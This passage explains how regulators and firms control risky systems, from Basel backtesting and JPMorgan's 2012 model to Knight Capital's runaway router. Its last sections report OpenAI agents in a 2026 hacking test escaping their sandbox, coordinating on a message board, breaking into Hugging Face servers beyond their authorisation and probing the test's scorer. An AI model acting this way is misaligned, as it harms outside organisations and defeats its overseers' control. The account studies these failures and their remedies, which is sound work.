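In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets common standards, decided to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed for their trading. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks needed capital of roughly three times their value at risk over ten days, so a bank with a ten-day value at risk of $100 million needed about $300 million. Because a bank could lower its requirement by predicting smaller losses, the Committee needed a way to catch banks whose predictions were too optimistic.

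### Counting the bad days

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) describes the test. Each day the bank compares its trading result with the one-day value at risk that its model had predicted. A day on which it loses more than that is called an exception. Every quarter it counts the exceptions over the past twelve months, or about 250 trading days. The count puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone and determines the number by which it must multiply its value at risk:

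| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital if value at risk is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | $300 million |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $340 million |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $350 million |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $365 million |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $375 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $385 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $400 million |

The increases are meant to correct the model's mistake. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. If profits and losses follow the normal bell curve, the loss at the 99% level is about 1.14 times the loss at the 98% level, so raising the multiplier from 3 to about 3.4 makes up the difference. Extreme losses are usually more common than the bell curve implies, which the Committee also considered when choosing the increases.

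A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but some years will be worse than others. If each day is independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For no exceptions this is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. For one, two, three and four exceptions it is 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These add up to 89.2%, so the chance of five or more is

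1 − 0.892 = 0.108

or about 11%. The same calculation gives about a 0.03% chance of ten or more. If 100 banks all had correct models, about 11 of them would leave the green zone in a typical year through bad luck alone, but it would be surprising if even one reached the red zone.

### Punishing a sound model or passing a bad one

A supervisor who relies on this count can make two kinds of mistake. One is to penalise a bank whose model is sound but had an unlucky year. The other is to pass a bank whose model is bad but had a lucky year. The Committee calculated how often each would happen if there were a single pass mark. Here a "98% model" is one whose predicted loss really covers only 98% of days, and likewise for a "97% model":

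| Exceptions needed to fail | Sound model fails | 98% model passes | 97% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

No pass mark does well in every column, because a strict one fails many sound models and a lenient one passes most of the bad ones. The difference between 97% and 99% coverage matters because, under a normal distribution, the correct value at risk is nearly 25% larger than the 97% model's figure.

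This is why the Committee chose three zones instead of one pass mark. In the yellow zone, the supervisor presumes that the bank should hold more capital unless the bank shows that its model is fundamentally sound. The Committee wrote that it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", so the cause of each exception matters. If an overseas office reported its positions wrongly, the increase should apply. If a sudden jump in volatility made nearly every model fail, the supervisor may decide against it. In the red zone, the increase is automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, such as a single market upheaval that causes many exceptions at once and so violates the independence assumption behind the 0.03% figure.

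Putting the burden of proof on the bank is harsher at the lower end of the yellow zone than it looks. Suppose one model in ten is a 97% model and the rest are sound. A sound model has a 6.7% chance of exactly five exceptions, and a 97% model has a 10.9% chance. The probability that a bank with five exceptions has a bad model is then

(0.1 × 0.109) / (0.1 × 0.109 + 0.9 × 0.067) ≈ 15%

With nine exceptions it is about 93%. So a bank with five exceptions has to prove its innocence even though it is probably innocent.

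That would be unacceptable in a criminal trial, but requiring extra capital is a much milder measure. The bank keeps the money, and the requirement can apply even if nobody was harmed. The increase is best seen as a condition on permission to continue, which a supervisor can reasonably impose on weaker evidence than a court would need to punish someone.

The same arithmetic shows why nobody could test the acid company in this way. Suppose it claims that the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000 a year, but the true chance is 1 in 100. It would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without an escape, compared with about 99% if its claim were correct.

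### The rule today

During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, some large banks had far more than ten exceptions in a year. The Committee later based the capital calculation on expected shortfall instead of value at risk. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, so unlike value at risk, it depends on whether those days would cost $11 million or $1 billion. *The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book*, a journal article about the reform, notes that value at risk is still a central measure for backtesting.

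The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the version of the standard in effect since January 2023, defines the zones by the same numbers of exceptions, though the yellow zone is now called amber. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and reaches 2.00 in the red zone, so the largest penalty is still a one-third increase. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

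Several details make the test harder to pass by accident or manipulation. The bank now has to compare its prediction with both its actual profit or loss and the profit or loss it would have made if it had left the previous evening's positions unchanged. It counts exceptions for each and uses the higher total. A day on which it can't calculate one of the figures normally counts as an exception too, so missing data doesn't help a bank pass.

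Each trading desk must also pass its own test. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, the bank must use the regulators' standard formula for that desk instead of its own model. A correct model would average 2.5 and 6.25 exceptions a year, respectively, so these limits leave ample room for bad luck. A separate test checks whether the risk model's daily profits and losses match those from the desk's own pricing systems. A desk that does badly enough on that test also loses the use of its model.

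The Committee can't impose its standards, and the major financial centres have been slow to apply them. In the UK, banks may keep their existing models until the new rules for models start on 1 January 2028, according to A&O Shearman's *Draft Capital Requirements Regulation Market Risk Transitional Provision Regulations 2026*. American regulators published a new proposal in March 2026 but set no date for compliance. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, report that without a date, risk managers will struggle to get money for the work.

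Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) explains that the EU has responded by temporarily relaxing parts of the model tests, so that its banks do not face tougher rules than foreign competitors. That reason is understandable but unrelated to how well the models work.

### JPMorgan's new model

The capital rules give a bank a motive to choose a flattering model, and the multiplier alone doesn't remove it. Suppose a bank with an honest value at risk of $100 million, which needs $300 million of capital, switches to a model that reports half as much risk. Losses exceed the new figure so often that the bank ends up in the red zone with a multiplier of 4. It then needs

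4 × $50 million = $200 million

which is still a third less than before. The test only deters this if the supervisor also makes the bank repair the model or stop using it.

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, adopted a model that halved the reported risk of its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office's traders in London had bought and sold huge amounts of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies will repay their debts. That month, the office's positions pushed both the office and the whole bank over their limits on value at risk.

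The office got approval for a new model instead of having the traders reduce their positions. The model took effect on 30 January and, according to a US Senate subcommittee that investigated the affair, cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. The limit no longer constrained the traders, and they kept adding to the portfolio. Its net size, measured by the amount of debt the contracts covered, grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion at the end of March.

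The bank's own investigators later examined the model. An analyst in the office had developed it, although he had never built a value-at-risk model before. It ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but divided it by their sum instead. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the change should have been 10 / 105, or 9.5%. The spreadsheet made it 10 / 210, or 4.8%. The mistake halved the measured movements and so made the portfolio look calmer than it was. (In 1996 the Basel Committee had listed a computer that divides by the wrong number among the possible reasons for an exception.)

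The model needed approval from a separate group at the bank, but the investigators found evidence that the group had hurried because the office was pressing for an answer. The group approved the model on condition that the office make improvements, which the office never finished.

The people who run an activity often understand its risks best, which is a good reason to let them model those risks. The traders' office thought, perhaps sincerely, that the old model exaggerated the danger. But a careful person would be especially suspicious of a new model that halved the reported risk in the same month that the office exceeded its limit under the old one. The bank needed reviewers who did not stand to gain from the answer and who had the time and authority to reject the new model.

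Backtesting would have caught such a model eventually. If daily results follow a bell curve, losses exceed half of the correct value at risk on about one day in eight, so a model that reports half the true risk should reach five exceptions in around 40 trading days. But the 1996 capital test looked at the whole bank's results, so profits elsewhere in the bank could hide the effects of one office's bad model. Later tests of individual desks address that weakness. Even 40 days may be too long, because in 2012 that was enough time for the traders to make the portfolio far larger.

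On 10 May, after about 70 trading days, JPMorgan announced that it had lost about $2 billion and gone back to the old model. It also raised the office's reported average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The losses eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

Even the corrected figure gave little warning of a loss that large. One-day value at risk measures how much a bank might lose in a single day. JPMorgan's losses built up over months, in a portfolio too big to sell quickly without moving prices against the bank. A better model would have made the traders stop earlier, but it would not have shown how much they could lose by continuing.

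In 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to four American and British regulators, and another $100 million to the US regulator of derivatives markets. Together the penalties equaled about a sixth of the loss. The regulators fined the bank for its conduct, not simply for making a bad bet. They cited weak risk controls, accounts that were wrong because traders had overvalued their positions to hide losses, and huge, reckless sales at the end of February. Prosecutors also charged two traders over the valuations, but dropped the charges in 2017.

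Shareholders bore most of the $6.2 billion loss, so no one like Fletcher or the people of Bikini was waiting for compensation. The bank also kept its licence.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

JPMorgan's traders had chosen their positions, but three months after the bank's announcement, the stockbroker Knight Capital bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody there wanted to trade. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, published the findings of its investigation as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

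Knight used an automated router to send orders to stock exchanges. The router split each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those out until it had filled the parent. It still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. While Power Peg was in use, a counter had added up the shares already traded so that the code would stop when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program. Nobody tested whether Power Peg would still work if something switched it on. It would not have, because it could no longer detect when an order was complete.

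In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange trading programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or software switch, that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code onto the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check, and nobody noticed. As a result, the flag would start the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

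The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when pre-market orders reached the router. Before 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The Deepwater Horizon crew, by contrast, saw the pressure reading and explained it away. But an operator that collects warnings and has nobody to read them is still responsible for missing one.

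When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending child orders continuously. Over about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders had already been filled, but it did not pass this information to the router.

Senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, so anyone watching had to know it already. The screen also lagged on busy days, including this one.

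Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and staff tried to find the problem while the router was still trading. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, because orders that arrived at those servers then started Power Peg there too.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router had been out of control.

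### The market access rule

The rule that Knight broke was less than two years old. A broker with market access can send orders directly to an exchange. Before 2010, some brokers also let customers such as high-speed trading firms send orders under the broker's name, and the broker didn't check them first. If a customer's program malfunctioned, the broker might not find out until after the trades had gone through.

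In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It requires brokers to have controls that are "reasonably designed" to limit the risks of market access, whether the orders come from customers or from the broker's own trading. The controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm above a preset limit, as well as orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or seem to be duplicates. Every year the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

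The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), which announced the rule, says these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A broker may buy its software from someone else, but it can't let a customer or supplier set the limits. It may assign certain regulatory checks to another registered broker that knows the final customer better, but it remains responsible if those checks fail.

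This requirement exists for the same reason that JPMorgan's choice of model looks so bad. A customer in a hurry to trade has little interest in a control that blocks his orders, and a supplier may care more about selling software than about stopping trades. The broker also has a reason to be lenient, because it earns money from the orders, but the SEC can inspect and fine it. Brokers have not always followed the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings by the body that oversees American brokers, criticises firms that relied on suppliers' controls without understanding them or let a trading venue set their limits.

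This control is mostly the power to start or stop the activity, the first kind of control the acid company had. Nobody at Knight could have reviewed 4 million trades one by one, but the firm could have installed a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and shut the router down when the two no longer matched.

### A violation that came before the loss

The SEC did not accuse anyone at Knight of wanting the trades, and it did not need to. Knight had connected the router to the market and the orders went out in its name, so they were Knight's orders. The people who traded with Knight could hold it to them as well. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, where prices had moved furthest, and Knight had to honour the rest. (AI agents that act without instructions raise a harder version of this problem, because Power Peg did only what its code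 told it to do.)

The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule "willfully". A footnote in the order explains that under American securities law, this word means only that a person "knows what he is doing", not that he knows he is breaking a rule. Knight met this standard because it knew it was running a brokerage with the controls it had. The finding of "wilful misconduct" in the case against BP was much more serious.

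The timing is the clearest evidence that the violation lay in the controls. The SEC concluded that they had been inadequate since at least 14 July 2011, when the market access rule first took effect. On that view, Knight had been breaking the rule for more than a year before the router malfunctioned, and would still have been breaking it if the technician had remembered the eighth server. A broker with reasonably designed controls could in principle lose the same $460 million without breaking the rule. The rule therefore resembles negligence, except that a violation doesn't require damage.

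Knight's controls were a long way below that standard. The SEC thought that a written procedure for checking the new code could have prevented the whole accident. Suppose this would have taken a second technician a few hours, at a cost of $500. The check was then worth making if the chance that it would prevent a $460 million loss was greater than

500 / 460,000,000

or 1 in 920,000. People forget to copy files far more often than that. Most such slips cost little, but even if only one in a thousand led to a disaster of this size, the check would have been worth its price.

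Knight had also received a warning. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether other systems might send bad orders for other reasons.

Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls and concluded that they were good enough. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. When the SEC (2013) announced the case, the head of the investigating unit said that brokers must ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". The reviewers made the same mistake as the planners of Castle Bravo, who added safety margins within a model that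 was wrong.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate. By mistake it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that he believed he was certifying the right thing, but it still treated the certificate as a violation. His honest belief made him less blameworthy, but it didn't improve the controls, and the certificate was meant to make somebody senior find out whether they worked.

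Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss. Penalties under this rule do not seem to be proportional to losses. In 2015 Goldman Sachs paid $7 million over a faulty program that had sent out thousands of mispriced options orders, which was 18% of its loss of about $38 million.

The accident still mattered in practice. Knight's was the first case that the SEC brought under the rule, and the SEC probably would not have looked so closely at the router if nothing had gone wrong. Other brokers may have had equally poor controls in July 2012 but better luck. The rule is meant to reduce the role of chance by requiring brokers to keep a written description of their controls, which an inspector can read before there is an accident. Knight's description was incomplete, and for nearly a year after the rule took effect it left out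 a trading desk that had recently made erroneous trades. An inspector who asked for the description could have found a violation before the accident.

Liability gives operators a reason to prevent the losses they can foresee, but it does much less about those they have not thought of. The usual economic argument for liability is that operators will take sensible precautions if they have to bear the cost of accidents. Knight bore most of the cost of its $460 million trading error, which nearly destroyed the firm. It needed $400 million from outside investors within days and merged with a rival the following year. Yet the prospect of such a loss had not persuaded Knight to pay for a cheap check, probably because nobody there had imagined the accident. This is an argument for rules that require particular controls.

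The unwanted trades also affected outsiders. They moved prices by more than 5% in 75 of the stocks, and by more than 10% in 37 of those. Some investors trading that morning therefore got worse prices, and others got better ones. It would be difficult to work out who lost, by how much, and whether the same people had gained on another trade. The $12 million went to the US Treasury.

The SEC let Knight continue operating but required it to hire an independent consultant to review how it wrote and installed software, its routers and trading limits, and its emergency procedures for staff. Knight could propose an alternative to a recommendation, but had to follow the consultant's recommendation if they couldn't agree. The consultant then had to certify that the controls were reasonably designed, and return within six months to check that Knight was using them. Knight couldn't dismiss the consultant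 without the SEC's permission, or hire the consultant for other work until two years after the review ended. JPMorgan's model reviewers had no such protection from the people whose work they reviewed.

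## OpenAI's July 2026 test and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. Nobody had told them to, whereas Knight's router was only following its code. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. OpenAI was testing these agents to find out how dangerous its models were.

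### A test of hacking ability

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to exploit a weakness in software and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it runs such tests before releasing a model, to learn what the model can do and what safeguards it needs.

Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI was already selling. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never meant to release this second model.

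Customer versions of the models have filters that block dangerous hacking, instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that can review risky actions. OpenAI left these safeguards off because it couldn't measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do it. That was a good reason, but leaving them off made safety depend much more on containment. After the incident, OpenAI found that the customer setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during this test.

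OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and meant to keep them apart from one another. But agents often need standard software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these through a shared internal service that had internet access. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in that service.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. The acid company had also tested its wall, but with water rather than acid. OpenAI's technical report similarly describes the controls as based on its "understanding of the threat at the time", which turned out to be an underestimate.

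### What the agents did

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, after a short interruption. By the next day, agents had reached the internet and set up a message board inside the shared service. OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine what happened, two from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

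On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet. The next day, agents used stolen access and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run commands on its servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

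None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the right flag, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got it, which it didn't. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

In their written reasoning, some agents judged the attack to be out of bounds. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" but that the goal was to find a solution. A second stopped because of similar doubts, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. A few called the attack unethical and did not take part.

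Published accounts give different dates because they start from different events. OpenAI counts from 8 July, when its agents first got online in this series of tests. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face traced the first action it could recover to the early hours of 9 July and the intrusion into its live systems to 11 July. California's figure of about two and a half days covers only the period from 11 to 13 July.

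The numbers also measure different things. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. The figure of about 17,000 in early reports counts the actions that Hugging Face reconstructed from its records. Dubach adds the daily totals and gets 17,613.

### Who noticed

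Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's own research network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to part of it, and unusual activity there set off an alert. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI blocked the test that day, a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack, and disclosed its role on 21 July.

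California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI has published a different account, in which its own alert came first and Hugging Face helped it work out what had happened. Either way, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was going on.

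Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used someone's account at a fourth company to store what they had taken. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected. The agents also altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the change never reached its live service. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

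### Admissions, findings and allegations

OpenAI has admitted that it did not run its misconduct monitors on these tests. The monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and OpenAI already used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. It says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also concedes that some early signs should have led it to respond sooner, and that the incident "should never have occurred".

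Wijk and colleagues confirmed the scale of the attack and examined the agents' behaviour, but they did not check OpenAI's whole account. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models. It could remove confidential information from their report, and they say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

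Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. Most of what we know about the warnings in May therefore comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are fairly credible because they damage the company. Its claim that monitoring would have caught the attack needs more caution, because OpenAI tuned the monitors with hindsight and no outsider has published a check.

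California goes further, alleging that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its oversight and broke its own internal policies. No court had ruled on these allegations when the state filed its complaint.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. Although the figure is attributed to OpenAI, its only public source is the state, which is suing the company.

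It is also unclear what the 80 cases were. The attorney general's office called the attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases and that they have not been confirmed as cyberattacks. "Lost control" could describe anything from a break-in to an agent opening a web page it should not have. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* reports that OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

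### The warnings before the attack

The agents had been trying to reach the internet for two months. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent that could not complete its task offline tried to connect and failed. Within days, agents were leaving one another messages in the shared service, and on 26 May some got online. One agent had already used someone else's exposed credential to search Hugging Face's website for a missing file.

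OpenAI pieced together much of this afterwards, but its staff saw parts of it at the time:

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the incident in July did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
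| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | Staff took the service offline, closed the holes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The one on 5 July is the hardest to excuse. Before May, OpenAI could perhaps have argued that its containment was good and that no agent had ever defeated it. By 5 July, it knew that agents in this same test had taken over the service that containment depended on. Like the pressure reading on the Deepwater Horizon, this was evidence about the barrier the operator relied on. Closing the known holes did not show there were no others, and the agents found another within about a day.

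Somebody with the authority to stop the test needed to know what the staff had seen in May. OpenAI's best reply is that the flaws were new and that no one person had put the signs together, but an operator can't make its prediction reasonable by leaving what it knows scattered among teams.

The kind of harm was much easier to foresee than how it came about. OpenAI was asking agents to hack, with most of their safeguards off, and some had already broken out. The scale of the attack still surprised people, and one of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident". Few would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board.

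Outsiders had also published general warnings. By early June, METR had produced a 320-page report on the risks of AI agents, with support from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, agents often cheated to raise their scores and could exploit gaps in monitoring. But the report concluded that their schemes failed under thorough investigation, which could give OpenAI some reassurance only if somebody was investigating.

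When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the attack, it found that training had rewarded the research model for some kinds of cheating, and that the model had tried to probe computer systems more often as training went on. A careful operator might have looked for this earlier, but OpenAI did not have these results in July.

The impossible tasks are a more awkward case. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

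(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI worked out this connection after the attack. But the test's creators had said that some of the tasks might be impossible, and the agent that tried to get out on 8 May had also been stuck on a task it couldn't complete.

As a precaution, OpenAI could have set the unsolved tasks aside until it had better containment, or let agents report without penalty that a task was impossible. It would have lost some information, because it would learn something important from the first model to solve one of these tasks. But that loss would have been small compared with the harm of an attack on another company.

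### The Australian health portal and the wiki

California's complaint alleges that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's models obtained data there that was not public. If that is right, Hugging Face was not the first outside organisation that the agents harmed.

OpenAI could have treated the break-in as a warning in July only if it knew about it by then. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that OpenAI had notified four Australian government bodies by 26 September. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that OpenAI discovered the break-in during the review it began after the Hugging Face attack. If so, OpenAI missed the warning rather than ignored it, and the question is whether reasonable monitoring would have caught an agent breaking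 into a government website.

OpenAI has not always disclosed such episodes promptly. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The day after the researchers published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. So the lack of an earlier announcement is only weak evidence that OpenAI knew nothing.

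### OpenAI's answer and what it changed

When California sued, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. There is some support for this reply. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee containment.

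But this reply makes it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. If every laboratory knows that agents escape, a reasonable laboratory plans for an escape. The fact that competitors ran similar risks doesn't help much either, since a whole industry can be careless, as the tug owners without radios were. The reply works better as a complaint about fairness or an argument for rules that cover everyone.

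By 25 July, OpenAI had shut down the research model and stopped training models derived from it. It removed the shared service from the sandboxes and began building stronger barriers between its tests and the internet. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a severe alert goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, a kind of rule Knight Capital lacked when its router malfunctioned.

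The company also paused some training of models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI said in a later post, *Path to Astra*, that it had lifted that hold on 28 August, two days after publishing its technical report. It was searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*.

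These steps count in OpenAI's favour when the question is whether it may continue. They count for less on blame, because several were available beforehand. OpenAI didn't have to invent monitoring after the attack, only to switch it on for these tests. (American courts usually don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, since that would discourage people from making them.)

### Misconfigured tests and underestimated models

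OpenAI was right that other laboratories had this problem too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that a malicious software package published by one model had run on 15 outside systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). NPR reports that Meta has also found that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, but NPR does not give the cause or mention any such incident at Google.

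An operator misconfigures a test if it sets the test up differently than it intended, for example by leaving a connection open. It underestimates the model if it builds the barrier as planned and the model gets past it. These two mistakes affect the excuse of expected safety differently.

A laboratory that misconfigures a test can honestly say that it meant to contain the model, but it predicted safety for a different test from the one it ran. Knight made much the same mistake with its eighth server, and the remedy is similarly routine. A second person can check the settings, and the laboratory can test the connections before it runs the model. These checks take little effort, so the newness of AI doesn't excuse omitting them.

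Underestimating a model is closer to the Castle Bravo planners' mistake about the cloud. A laboratory can check every setting and still be wrong about what a new model can do, particularly if it is running the test to find that out. That uncertainty gives the laboratory a better excuse the first time, but it is also a reason to build containment for a more capable model than it expects.

Most real incidents probably involve some of each. A misconfigured test might give a model a way out, but the laboratory may also have been wrong about whether the model would use it to attack someone. Anthropic's incidents, as the company described them, seem to have resulted more from misconfiguration. OpenAI's sandbox mostly worked as designed, and the agents got past it by finding previously unknown flaws.

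So underestimation better describes how OpenAI's agents first got out in May. It explains what happened in July much less convincingly, because OpenAI's staff had by then seen agents get online and take over the shared service. OpenAI had the evidence it needed to correct its estimate, but after two days of repairs it resumed testing with the monitors still off.

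## The lawsuits against OpenAI and whether autonomy is a defence

Whether OpenAI broke the law by resuming its test depends on which law a plaintiff uses. Some laws apply only if OpenAI intended the break-in or knew about it. OpenAI's intention to keep the test contained is a strong defence under those laws, but a weaker one against claims about carelessness, danger to the public or misleading statements.

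By mid-November 2026, three suits were relying on the attack:

| Plaintiff | Date | Main claims | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group | 29 September | Breach of California's anti-hacking law, unfair business practices | An injunction |
| The People of California, through the Attorney General | 16 November | Public nuisance, unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Court-ordered safeguards, civil penalties, surrender of profits |
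| Florida's Attorney General | Suit on 1 June, new motion on 28 September | Deceptive practices, negligence, failure to warn, public nuisance | A temporary ban on developing new models without outside approval |

No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable for the attack. Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, but California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the company indicated it would not take legal action, and that the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September to buy it.

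### Intentional access under federal law

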